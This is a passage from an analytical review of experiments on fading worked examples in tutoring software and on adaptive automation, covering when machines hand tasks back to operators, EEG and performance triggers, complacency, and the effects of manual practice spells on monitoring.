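Comparing adaptive fading with the other two groups combined also makes the result harder to interpret. If students without examples did badly and fixed fading worked just as well as adaptive fading, the adaptive group could still beat the combined average. Otieno and colleagues also report a significant trend, with adaptive fading best, fixed fading next and no examples last, but such a trend can arise mainly from the gap between the best and worst groups. The evidence that adaptive fading beats no examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats a fixed schedule.

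In the classroom experiment, 51 tenth-graders at a rural Pennsylvania high school spent about five hours on a unit about angles. The adaptive group's advantage had appeared on both tests in the laboratory, but in the classroom it appeared only on the delayed test, and only over the group without examples. The classroom effect looks much larger, at 0.96, but the comparison includes only 22 students. If they were evenly split between the groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.8, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

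The delayed advantage could mean that adaptive fading helps students retain what they learn, or it could be due to which students happened to take the later test. The larger figure is no reason to think that fading works better in classrooms.

Otieno and colleagues also reexamined data from the 57 laboratory students to see which kind of mistake best predicted test scores. They correlated students' proportions of errors during practice with their later scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell in a perfectly straight line as errors increased, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

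| Later test | Errors in answers | Errors in explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems, same day | −0.34 | −0.65 |
| New settings, same day | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| Familiar problems, a week later | −0.16 | −0.41 |
| New settings, a week later | −0.12 | −0.49 |

Explanations were better predictors than answers in every case. Two of the three groups began with the answers filled in, so they had fewer to get wrong, which may partly explain why answers predicted so little. Still, the finding supports asking for explanations before removing a step.

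### Fewer steps on the screen

Designers can also fade supports other than worked examples. Much tutoring software breaks a problem into labelled boxes, one for each step, for the student to fill in. The boxes show her what to do next, but she still has to solve each step herself.

Reddig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, tested whether to fade these boxes in Apprentice Tutors, an algebra program that technical colleges in the US state of Georgia offer as optional practice. Students in earlier focus groups had said all the boxes overwhelmed them, and most students with access to the program never finished a problem.

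The experiment ran during the 2024–25 school year in nine College Algebra sections with the same instructor. Only 110 of the roughly 386 students used the tutor. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of three interfaces for the semester:

- *Full scaffolding* showed every step, and students had to complete them all.
- *Adaptive scaffolding* began with every step and hid more of them as the student's estimated mastery rose, starting with the later ones. At 25% mastery she saw the first 75% of the steps, and at 75% mastery she saw the first 25%.
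- *On-demand scaffolding* began with only a box for the final answer. A button added steps one at a time from the beginning, and the student had to complete any that she added.

Students with the adaptive interface could also bring hidden steps back, and everyone could ask for hints. The table compares the results. The grade differences in the second row come from a model that adjusts for differences between sections, so they are smaller than the gaps between the raw averages. The last row shows probabilities calculated from the reported odds.

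| Measure | Full | Adaptive | On-demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average course grade | 65% | about 76% | 79% |
| Grade difference from full (95% interval) | – | 7.6 points (−0.4 to 15.6) | 9.8 points (1.7 to 18.0) |
| Extra problems completed (95% interval) | – | 68 (−68 to 205) | 239 (101 to 377) |
| Probability of finishing a problem once started | 35% | 50% | 65% |

On-demand scaffolding significantly improved grades compared with full scaffolding, while adaptive scaffolding narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). The two estimated effects differ by only about two points, and each is uncertain by about eight in either direction, so the results don't show that on-demand scaffolding is better than fading. The paper's numbers also don't quite match, because the three groups add up to 109 students but the models of grades use 115 observations.

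The benefit to engagement is clearer. Exponent problems had about three boxes in the full interface, and factoring problems had 10 to 20. With full scaffolding, students finished 56% of the exponent problems they started and about 27% of the factoring problems. On-demand scaffolding raised the odds of completion for both, and raised them more for factoring problems. Students given the adaptive interface were also more likely to finish the problems they started, but they did not complete significantly more problems overall.

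Reddig and colleagues' analysis supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that students earned better grades mainly because they practised more. They attribute 28% of the grade advantage to the extra problems, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to 137%, so the extra problems could explain none of the advantage or all of it. Each extra problem was associated with about a hundredth of a point on the final grade, so 239 problems would add less than three points. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign how much students practised, and more motivated students might both solve more problems and earn higher grades.

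They also mention an explanation that doesn't involve practice. Like the on-demand interface, exams require an answer without listing the steps, so students who used that interface may have been better prepared for the exam format.

In the tutor's records, errors also fell faster with practice in both flexible interfaces than in the full one. But the researchers counted a problem as error-free only if the student made no mistakes, and a screen with 15 boxes gives more chances to make a mistake than a screen with one. The course grades are better evidence because they come from work outside the tutor.

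The researchers give several reasons why the adaptive interface may have fallen short. It opened with the same long list of boxes that had put students off. It also hid steps according to a student's average mastery of the whole problem, so it could show a step she knew and hide one she didn't. If she could multiply out a bracket but not divide, removing the later steps would take away the prompt she needed. The tutor also used the same knowledge-tracing parameters for every skill, without fitting them to student data. A better adaptive design might begin with few steps and add more when the student struggles.

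None of this tests the faded worked examples in the geometry tutor. Removing a worked step means the student has to do more of the solution, whereas removing a box leaves the same solution to find with less guidance about the order of the steps.

### The assistance dilemma

All these experiments bear on the assistance dilemma, the choice between giving a learner more or less help. Koedinger and Vincent Aleven set it out in 2007 in *Exploring the assistance dilemma in experiments with Cognitive Tutors*. Students who are shown the next line may copy it without thinking, but if they have to find it themselves, they may waste ten minutes or give up. To resolve the dilemma, designers need to know how much help is right for a particular student and step.

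The experiments on fading rule out simply continuing to show examples. In a related experiment with the database program SQL-Tutor, students who only studied examples learned less than those who only solved problems or who alternated between examples and problems. Novices learned most by alternating, while advanced students did equally well with problems alone. Together with the engineering experiment, this result gives reasonable support for giving beginners solved steps at first and removing those steps over time.

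The case for removing solution steps adaptively is weaker. Salden's experiments suggest that adaptive removal works better than having no examples, but they don't show how much better it is than a sensible fixed schedule. A school with a good fixed schedule would have little reason to switch on this evidence alone.

The experiments also don't show when a solved step stops helping and starts to hinder. To find out, researchers would have to measure students' mastery of each skill, remove the corresponding steps at randomly chosen levels of mastery, and test the students later without the tutor. They would probably need hundreds of students, since any difference between removing a step at 70% mastery and at 90% is likely to be small.

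The dilemma is also harder because help varies in its form and in who controls it, as well as in amount. In the Cognitive Tutor experiments, students could still ask for a hint when the tutor stopped solving a step for them, so hints may have replaced some of the lost help. Reddig and colleagues' on-demand interface changed how much help students saw and also let them decide when to see it. It did well among adults who had chosen to open the tutor and had probably met much of the algebra at school. The researchers acknowledge that some learners may not judge their own needs well.

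Their experiment also shows that learners may quit before they learn anything from a tutor that displays every step. The laboratory studies could hardly have detected this, because students in a 90-minute experiment usually stay until the end, whereas someone practising algebra after work can close the program.

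## Rules that decide when a machine returns a task

Because adaptive automation passes tasks back and forth, its designers have to choose a *trigger*, the condition that sets off each transfer.

In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski repeat a standard list of triggers: critical events in the mission, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of how the operator thinks, and hybrids of these. Designers can also try to measure workload itself, or ignore the operator's state and return the task on a schedule.

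### Events and schedules

A *critical-event* trigger depends on events outside the cockpit or control room. Someone decides in advance which events matter and what the machine should do about each. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of AEGIS, a US Navy system for defending ships, whose rules the ship's commander set to suit the operation. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft came within a certain range, but the operator still had to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, for attacks that left too little time to react, the system ran the ship's defences without the operator. The rules were few and simple so that planners could understand their consequences.

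De Greef and Arciszewski's design for naval command centres uses events as a safety net. The machine steps in if the crew has not identified a ship or aircraft by the time it crosses a set distance, or has not engaged an incoming missile. This helps an operator who has time to spare but has overlooked something.

Event triggers fire regardless of how the operator is coping, so a pilot with plenty of spare capacity loses the task along with one who is struggling. They also miss events that nobody foresaw. None of these examples specifies when the operator gets the task back.

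A *fixed schedule* returns the task at set times, regardless of conditions. A plant might return one process to manual control for 20 minutes in every shift, which is roughly what Bainbridge suggested, and experimenters have tried a single ten-minute return. Operators get practice even on quiet shifts, and they know when to expect it. But the return may come during an emergency, and everyone gets the same practice, including people who did the job by hand that morning. A plant could let operators postpone a return, as long as someone tracks how often they do.

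### Workload and brain signals

Another kind of trigger responds to *workload*, the demands on a person relative to their capacity. The system estimates workload, takes over a task when the estimate is above an acceptable range, and returns one when it is below.

Estimating a person's workload is the hard part. Laboratory researchers often add a small secondary task, such as responding to a light, and treat slow responses as a sign that the person has little capacity left. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unfeasible in real work. Reducing workload to a single number can also be misleading, because a pilot with too much to look at may have no trouble listening, so taking over his radio would not help him much.

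Physiological signals, such as heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, can be measured without the extra task. They can also be measured when the operator does nothing visible, which matters because someone supervising automation may press very few buttons. But they are hard to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that the size of a brain wave, unlike a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, means little without details of the person and the recording. De Greef and Arciszewski add that the body reacts only after workload has risen, and that an operator who is working hard and coping can show the same signals as one who is failing.

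Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested a physiological trigger in research that NASA funded. They recorded each participant's electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity that electrodes pick up at the scalp, and calculated an engagement index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta, alpha and theta are the shares of the signal's power in three frequency bands, with beta the fastest. A higher index indicates more engagement. The computer averaged the index over 20 seconds, updated it every 2 seconds and compared it with the person's baseline from a 20-minute practice session.

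Participants used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target while they managed fuel levels and watched for failures in another automated system. The EEG rule was meant to keep engagement steady by returning the joystick task to the participant when engagement was low and automating it when engagement was high. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the person's state changes the task, which in turn changes the person's state.

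Forty undergraduates took part, and the analysis included 36 of them. Half controlled the switching through their own EEG. Each of the others received the same sequence of switches as a partner in the EEG group. This is a good control because both groups had the same amount of automation and differed only in whether its timing depended on their own brain activity.

After three 15-minute trials, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks or in reported workload. The EEG group detected 87% of the failures and the control group 77%, but the control group made slightly smaller errors in tracking and fuel management. The only benefit appeared in a test of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on, in which participants recalled dial readings. People whose attitudes made them prone to complacency about automation recalled about 55% of the readings, compared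 with 73% for the others, and they did worst when the switches did not follow their own EEG. That interaction was significant (p = 0.015), but it is one positive result among several measures and subgroups in a small sample.

Earlier experiments by Frederick Freeman and colleagues had found that EEG switching improved tracking, but they compared it with a reversed rule that pushed engagement to extremes. That rule was deliberately bad, so it was much easier to beat than an arbitrary schedule. Bailey and colleagues, who used such a schedule for comparison, found no significant performance advantage for EEG switching.

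### A rule that uses performance

An operator's results are easier to collect than brain signals. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had students keep the water in two reservoirs between set limits, click on a bar when it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The computer could take over the gauges, and in one version it did so when the water left its limits, when the student missed more than 10% of the high gauges, or when the student's reactions were much slower than usual for four screen updates in a row.

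In the first experiment, with 17 students, the computer sometimes also returned the gauges once performance had recovered. Students then made more *mode errors*, which here meant trying to reset a gauge the computer was handling. They did so on 9.4% of automated updates, compared with 6.1% when the computer took the gauges but the student chose when to take them back. In a second experiment, with 18 students, the computer sounded a tone and the student pressed a key to make each change. The extra mode errors disappeared, perhaps because the students had made the changes themselves.

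In some conditions of the second experiment, the computer acted only if performance stayed poor for two consecutive updates, rather than at the first lapse. Students then relied on automation for 45 updates instead of 57 and still caught 91.5% of the high gauges, compared with 93.1%. They also scored more points, but the difference was no longer significant once Montgomery gave students credit for the gauges that the computer reset.

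Montgomery used the same performance limits for taking over the gauges and returning them. That risks a loop in which help improves the operator's results, the machine returns the task, the results slip and the machine takes it over again. Engineers commonly prevent such loops with two thresholds, as in a thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The rule below applies two thresholds to Montgomery's task, with values invented for illustration. E is the percentage of the past minute in which the water was outside its limits.

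1. At the end of each minute, calculate E.
2. If the operator has the gauges and E has been at least 20% for two minutes in a row, the machine takes them.
3. If the machine has the gauges and E has been at most 5% for two minutes in a row, a tone sounds and the operator presses a key to take them back.
4. In all other cases, nothing changes.

The count of minutes restarts after each transfer. The table shows the rule over ten minutes and compares it with a simpler rule that gives the machine the gauges whenever E is above 12%. E is the same under both rules to keep the comparison simple, although in practice a transfer would affect it.

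| Minute | E | Who has the gauges next, two thresholds | Who has the gauges next, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Operator | Operator |
| 2 | 22% | Operator | Machine |
| 3 | 10% | Operator | Operator |
| 4 | 21% | Operator | Machine |
| 5 | 25% | Machine | Machine |
| 6 | 11% | Machine | Operator |
| 7 | 14% | Machine | Machine |
| 8 | 4% | Machine | Operator |
| 9 | 3% | Operator | Operator |
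| 10 | 13% | Operator | Machine |

Control of the gauges switches between the operator and the machine twice under the rule with two thresholds and seven times under the simpler one. The two-threshold rule is more stable but slower to help, since an operator in trouble has to wait through two minutes of poor performance.

The rule has to use the water levels because the operator makes no gauge errors to measure while the machine is handling the gauges. Good control of the water suggests that he has time for the gauges, but not that he can still read them well. An overloaded operator could also keep the water steady while neglecting everything else, because, as Montgomery notes, people may protect their main task by putting more effort into it.

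### The 2009 change-detection study

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used a performance trigger in a simulated reconnaissance mission. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground vehicle, answered radio messages, and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed that an icon on their map had moved. People often miss such changes when they are busy elsewhere on the screen, so the researchers treated the number of moves participants noticed as a sign of situation awareness.

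Each person completed 12 five-minute missions, four in each of three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified the drone's targets themselves. In the static condition, an automatic target-recognition aid took over that job halfway through. In the adaptive condition, the aid came on at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the four changes so far. It then stayed on until the mission ended, so the experiment tested a rule for giving help, not for returning work.

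The table shows the results for map changes and awareness questions after the halfway point, and the workload ratings for whole missions.

| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids were clearly better than none. The adaptive aid also beat the static one on map changes and workload, though not significantly on the awareness questions. The paper's results section lists a 54% adaptive gain in map changes, but a rise from 42.9% to 57.8% is about 35%, close to the 34% in its discussion.

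The more serious problem is that the two conditions were almost identical. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the adaptive aid came on at the same moment as the static aid and did the same job. It stayed off in the other four, all with the lighter workload. Even if the people in those four missions had gone from noticing no changes to noticing all of them, the average would have risen by only about 6 percentage points, and the reported difference is 15. The researchers also say that leaving out the people who did not get the aid did not change their statistical results. The adaptive rule therefore can't explain most of the advantage, which may be due to chance or to some unreported difference between the conditions.

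The researchers also report that the aid "levelled" performance, because people who had triggered it caught up with those who had not. Part of this is probably regression to the mean. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run has a 31% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four. People selected for a poor score on such a short test will tend to do better on the next one even without help.

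### Models of the operator

A system can also predict what the operator can handle or is trying to do, instead of measuring him. One approach uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and treats the pilot as a single cashier and each subsystem that needs attention as a customer. If the model predicts that an urgent subsystem will wait too long, the machine handles some of the others. Another approach compares the pilot's actions with stored scripts of goals and plans to infer what he intends, then offers help with it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 1992 that such models are only as good as the theory behind them, and that in combat an opponent will try to create situations that nobody has modelled.

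De Greef and Arciszewski combine a simple workload model with measures of performance. The model predicts workload from the number of ships and aircraft on an officer's screen and how many of them are suspect, hostile or unidentified. To test it, they gave 18 students scenarios with 9, 19 or 34 ships and aircraft, of which 1, 7 or 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. The students' reported workload rose significantly at each step. But the differences between scenarios were large and both numbers rose together, so the result doesn't show that the model could detect a moderate change in workload during a watch.

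The performance part uses the officer's reaction times and a comparison of his picture of the situation with the machine's. The machine keeps classifying and identifying every contact, even those the officer is handling. If the two pictures differ in more and more places, he may be falling behind, but he may also have information that the machine lacks. A related experiment with eight Dutch naval personnel found that adaptive support, triggered mainly by performance, clearly improved their results when they were busy. Their reported workload and trust did not differ with and without the support.

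### What a trigger for skill would have to measure

Almost all these triggers regulate workload or attention. None of the triggers that respond to the operator tracks how long it has been since that person last did the task themselves.

A performance trigger may even make a loss of skill worse. Suppose two operators work under the two-threshold rule, and one is out of practice at controlling the water. His water levels drift more, so the machine takes over the gauges sooner and keeps them longer. The rule makes sense for getting through a shift safely, but if he is also out of practice at the gauges, over a year he gets less chance to recover that skill than his more capable colleague.

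A rule that returns a task whenever workload is low gives people more to do, but it doesn't necessarily exercise the skills they need to practice. Any task that keeps a bored pilot busy satisfies the rule, so the machine could return the same task every time while another skill goes unused for months.

De Greef and Arciszewski write that studies have shown that adaptive automation maintains skills and improves performance, workload and situation awareness. They cite seven papers for these four benefits together. In one of them, Bailey and colleagues ran only 45 minutes of trials per person and did not test people again later, so their experiments are not evidence that a skill lasts.

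A trigger based on skill would need at least three kinds of information. The first is a record of each task the person has done by hand, with the date and conditions, because 50 descents in calm weather are little evidence of how well a pilot flies in a storm. The second is a recent measure of unassisted performance. The machine could get this through De Greef and Arciszewski's parallel calculation, in which it works out its own answer in the background. It could then score the operator's manual work against that answer without helping him. The third is an estimate of how quickly the skill fades, which standard knowledge tracing does not provide.

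With this information, the system could estimate when unassisted performance is likely to drop below an acceptable level and return the task before then. It could use skill to choose which task to return and roughly in which week, but it would still need a workload measure to pick a safe minute. People would still need a simulator to practice for emergencies.

### Letting the operator decide

With adaptable automation, the person chooses when to switch, so the system needs no sensors or models. De Greef and Arciszewski object that people who most need help are too busy to ask for it and would probably neglect the extra job of switching.

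A second experiment by Bailey and colleagues supports part of this objection. Another 40 undergraduates did the same tasks, and the researchers again analysed data from 36 of them. Half could press a button to automate the joystick task for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the others got the same switches as a partner and could not control them. The table compares both groups with the EEG group from the first experiment.

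| Measure | EEG switching | Button | Same switches as button group, no control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel-level error | 160 | 183 | 128 |
| Failures detected | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Dial readings recalled | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

People with the button reported significantly more workload and managed the fuel significantly worse than those who got the same help without choosing it. The EEG group's workload was also significantly lower than the button group's, by about 20%, but those two groups did not differ significantly on anything else.

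The button group seems to have found the work harder than the EEG group because its members had to decide when to switch, not because they had less automation. Most people with the button used automation only about 7% of the time, but the group in the last column had just as little and rated its workload close to the EEG group's. The extra load might be smaller with a better button, since a ten-second spell of automation is short and the researchers wonder whether it was appropriate.

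The researchers also found that people who pressed the button more often tracked worse, and they suggest that the switching distracted them. It could equally be that people pressed the button more often because they were struggling. The analysis also treated three trials from each of 18 people as 54 separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Human control had more favourable results in Montgomery's first experiment. When students made all the switches themselves, they made mode errors on only 1.4% of automated updates, far fewer than with any of the machine's rules. But they caught 86% of the high gauges, compared with 95% under the rule that relied most on automation. Operators who control the switching may keep better track of which tasks are automated but still get less done.

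User acceptance is another reason to keep some human control. The designers of the Pilot's Associate, an American programme to develop intelligent aids for fighter pilots, considered the pilot's consent essential, except when failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Parasuraman and colleagues add that pilots may dislike having a system monitor them in the cockpit, which would be a problem for any trigger based on their physiology or performance.

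The main argument against letting people choose when to take a task back for practice is that they won't practice if they don't feel they need to. While the automation works, an operator's mistakes never show, so he has no sign that his skill is fading. He may not notice until he is already handling a failure.

The evidence for this is mixed. The students in Bailey and colleagues' experiment kept doing the joystick task themselves even though they could have had help at any time, and earlier studies had also found that operators prefer manual control. But those students started out doing the task manually. In Montgomery's first experiment, students who controlled every switch left the gauges automated for only about 19 updates. When the computer took over the gauges and the same students chose when to take them back, they left them automated for 53 updates, compared with 30 when the computer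 also handed them back. They could have earned more points by taking the gauges back sooner. People may tend to leave a task as they find it, whether manual or automated. If so, an operator whose plant starts every shift on automatic would rarely choose to practice manual control.

People with a clear reason to practise may behave differently. The pilots who fly by hand do so to keep up their skills, and the Georgia algebra students who did well when they chose how many steps to see had exams to pass.

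Montgomery's second experiment suggests a compromise in which the system proposes a change and the person makes it. If a student ignored the tone, the display turned from white to blue, then green, yellow and red. A cockpit could use similar signals to prompt a pilot who has not flown an approach by hand for three weeks to do so. But Montgomery's signals depended on the students' performance at that moment, and neither she nor Bailey and colleagues asked anyone to take a task back just to keep in practice.

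## Effects of a manual spell on attention, and the cost of switching

Returning a task to an operator may not help them, even at a well-chosen moment. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America tested whether a short manual spell makes people better at noticing when automation fails.

They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a flight simulation for a personal computer. As Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe it, the participant does three tasks at once in separate windows on the screen:

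- *Tracking*: A green circle representing the aircraft drifts away from the centre of a window, and the participant uses a joystick to bring it back.
- *Fuel management*: Two main tanks each lose 800 gallons a minute. The participant has to hold both at 2,500 gallons by switching eight pumps on and off, and the pumps sometimes fail.
- *Engine monitoring*: Four gauges show the temperature and pressure of two engines. When a pointer moves away from its normal range, the participant has ten seconds to press the matching key.

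The computer can take over any of the three tasks. When it runs the engine task, it normally resets a stray pointer within four seconds. In the experiments on monitoring, it sometimes missed one, and the participant had to catch it.

### Missing failures while busy

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people are poor at noticing automation failures when they have other work to do. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives an early account of the experiment. Twenty-four adults did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored the engines. Sixteen engine malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

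*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of conference papers from a US Navy research programme, reports that participants using unchanging automation caught only about 32% of the malfunctions the computer missed. They detected more than 75% when they ran the gauges by hand. The drop was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better than the non-pilots, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70% by hand to about 55% with the automation.

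People whose computer varied in reliability did far better than people whose computer had constant reliability, catching more than 80% after the first 40 minutes. Whether the constant computer caught 9 malfunctions or 14 made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that steady automation leads to *complacency*, in which people assume all is well and stop checking.

Some of the drop may have occurred because participants were roughly following instructions. During manual practice, the experimenters asked them to give all three tasks equal attention. Once the computer took over monitoring the gauges, they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while still watching for anything it missed. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because participants with variable automation received the same ones and caught most of the failures without tracking or managing fuel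 any worse.

People also detected failures very efficiently when the engine task was their only task. So they can watch a gauge, but they tend to neglect it when a machine that seems reliable is monitoring it and other work competes for their attention.

### Ten minutes back at the gauges

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried a manual spell as a remedy. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand while the computer ran the engine task. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the computer. The researchers called this fixed schedule *model-based* because they assumed that anyone's monitoring would have slipped by then. In a *performance-based* group, people took over the task only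 if their monitoring until then had fallen short of a criterion. Control groups left the engine task to the computer throughout.

Two papers in Morrison's collection give figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The participants were 18 non-pilots, and the criterion was 57% of failures detected. During the first 40 minutes of automation, all the groups caught only about 35% of the failures. In the ten minutes after the computer resumed the engine task, the two groups that had taken the task back caught an average of 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group.

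One of the papers also reports an overall benefit of "about 62%", which could mean either the detection rate afterwards or the relative improvement. The two readings differ little, since a 62% improvement on 35% would bring detection to about 57%.

The advantage shrank over the remaining blocks. According to an overview in Morrison's collection, detection after the manual spell was about as good as at the start of the experiment, then declined at about the same rate as before. The spell seems to have restored detection without slowing its later decline.

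The experiment supports returning the task to people, but it doesn't help a designer choose between a performance-based rule and a fixed schedule. The two worked about equally well, but detection averaged 35% and the criterion was 57%, so most people in the performance-based group probably failed the test and took the gauges back. The two groups would then have had almost the same treatment. If the researchers divided the 18 participants equally, each group also had only six people.

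A further experiment let some participants refuse the return to manual control. Preliminary results showed the same benefit, which lasted for several ten-minute blocks. Neither forcing the return nor letting participants refuse it had a clear advantage.

Experienced pilots who took the gauges back also monitored better afterwards than pilots who did not. In another experiment, non-pilots took the gauges back twice, in the middle of the second and third sessions. Their detection after these spells was significantly better than before the first one. The researchers suggested that repeated manual spells might prevent the decline indefinitely, with more frequent ones where the work demands better monitoring. Two spells in one experiment are weak evidence that the benefit would last indefinitely, because people might get used to the interruptions as they do to the automation.

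### Why the spell might help

The 1996 design rules out time on the task as an explanation for the difference, because the control groups spent just as long at the simulator. It also rules out regression to the mean, because the fixed schedule returned the gauges to everyone in its group, whatever their scores.

It is much harder to say why the manual spell helped. People may have regained a current picture of how the pointers were behaving, the kind of feel for the plant that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get. That picture could plausibly fade within the hour, whereas any skill people relearned in ten minutes should have lasted longer than the benefit did. They had also not forgotten how to read a gauge, since they had detected most malfunctions by hand at the start.

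Another possibility is that people trusted the automation less after the manual spell. This is plausible because people in the 1993 experiment watched more carefully when the computer's reliability varied. During the manual spell, people had to deal with every malfunction, not just those the computer missed, so they saw how often the pointers strayed. They may have gone back to the automation expecting more trouble, even though they had seen no direct evidence of the computer's mistakes while doing the task themselves.

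The manual spell may also have relieved monotony. This explanation doesn't fit well with the 1993 finding that people detected failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do, which should have been the most monotonous condition. Still, any change of activity might refresh someone who has spent 40 minutes on the same three windows.

Habit may be a simpler explanation. People running the gauges by hand have to look at them every few seconds, and they may keep doing so for a while after the computer takes over. They look less often as they turn their attention back to tracking and fuel. Habit would explain both the immediate gain and its gradual loss, but so would a temporary fall in trust.

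The design can't separate these explanations because the control groups had no interruption. A better experiment would add a group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task. If that group improved as much, a break alone would be enough to explain the improvement. A second group could watch a replay of the gauges that showed every malfunction, so that they learned how often pointers stray without practicing the response. Tracking eye movements would show directly whether people looked at the gauges more often, and for how long.

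### Whether the return prevents more errors than it causes

Catching more of the computer's mistakes doesn't necessarily mean fewer engine malfunctions go unnoticed overall. The person works without the computer during the manual spell, and people running the gauges by hand missed about a quarter of the malfunctions.

The table shows this calculation for a 50-minute cycle with ten minutes of manual work and 40 of automation. It assumes, as in the experiments, that people catch 75% of malfunctions when working by hand, 30% of the computer's misses under continuous automation, and 60% of those misses after a manual spell. It also assumes, generously, that the 60% rate lasts for the full 40 minutes. In the last column, the computer keeps monitoring during the manual spell and catches its usual share of the malfunctions the person misses.

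| Malfunctions the computer catches | Missed by both, continuous automation | Missed by both, with a manual spell | Missed by both, manual spell with the computer as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| 87.5% | 8.8% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.4% |

Returning the gauges to the person clearly reduces missed malfunctions with the less reliable computer from the 1993 experiment, but makes almost no difference with the more reliable one. If the computer catches 99% of malfunctions, the manual spell increases the number missed more than sevenfold, because the person's own errors far outnumber the computer mistakes that better monitoring prevents.

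The calculation counts every malfunction equally, but a designer may care more about the rare times the automation fails completely, and may accept some extra small errors to have an alert operator when that happens. The 1993 experiment simulated such a failure by switching the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant reliability then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with variable reliability.

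Keeping the computer on as a backup avoids most of the drawbacks. It works only if the person takes responsibility for watching the gauges during the manual spell, and they may not if they know the computer will catch any mistake. The computer could reduce this risk by stepping in only just before a missed malfunction becomes harmful, so that the person has to respond first.

### Taking a task back after ten minutes

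People might also perform a task badly when they first take it back. In a 1991 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested for this with 24 non-pilots in four groups of six. Participants did four 30-minute blocks over two days. In each block, they did all three tasks manually for ten minutes, then the computer ran one of the tasks for ten minutes, and then they worked manually for another ten. The computer ran tracking for one group, the engine gauges for another and the fuel system for a third. The fourth group had no automation and spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task.

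The table compares the two manual periods, averaged over all the groups.

| Measure | Manual, before | Manual, after |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a gauge | 3.79 seconds | 3.47 seconds |
| Engine malfunctions detected | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel-level error | 464 | 443 |

People did slightly better after the middle period on three of the four measures and slightly worse on the fourth, but none of the differences was significant.

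Practice could have hidden a small loss in performance from switching, because the second manual period always came after the first and people were still improving. The group without automation is a useful comparison because it had the same manual practice. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 that the other groups did not differ significantly from it. But with six people in each group, only a large loss would probably have shown up.

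The researchers also averaged performance over ten minutes. If someone tracked badly for the first 15 seconds and normally for the rest, the average would barely change. A pilot who takes control close to the ground might not have 15 seconds to adjust.

In the same experiment, automating one task improved performance on the two remaining manual tasks by about 12% on average, even though participants were also supervising the automated one. The benefit was statistically reliable only in the first 30 minutes. Participants got better with practice at doing all three tasks by hand, but improved little or not at all when the computer was running one of them. The researchers suggested that people may need specific training in supervising automation, since the participants' initial training had all been manual.

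To check that participants were supervising the computer, the experimenters occasionally made it perform slightly worse than usual and asked them afterwards how many of these lapses they had noticed. Participants reported noticing about half of the lapses in tracking, 40% at the gauges and 25% in the fuel system. The lapses may have been harder to see in the fuel window.

An overview in Morrison based a design guideline on the absence of a switching cost, stating that short cycles of automation have "no negative consequences for manual task skills". The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Participants had been away from the task for ten minutes, which is long enough for attention to wander but hardly long enough for a skill to decay. All these experiments measured attention and performance within hours, or across two days at most, so none tested what happens to a skill over months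 of supervising automation.

### Switching every few seconds

A system that responds to small changes in workload could switch much more often than every ten minutes. *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (Scallen, Hancock and Duley, 1995) gives the example of Gulf War pilots, who often spent less than 30 seconds over a target and handed other tasks to the aircraft during that time.

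They tested six pilots, who averaged 3,708 flying hours, on a similar simulation with the same three kinds of task. The pilots always did the fuel and monitoring tasks by hand, while control of the tracking task alternated between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Each pilot completed nine five-minute conditions, which combined the three intervals with three levels of tracking difficulty. In about 10% of the automated spells, the computer handed tracking back early, so the pilots had to keep watching the tracking task.

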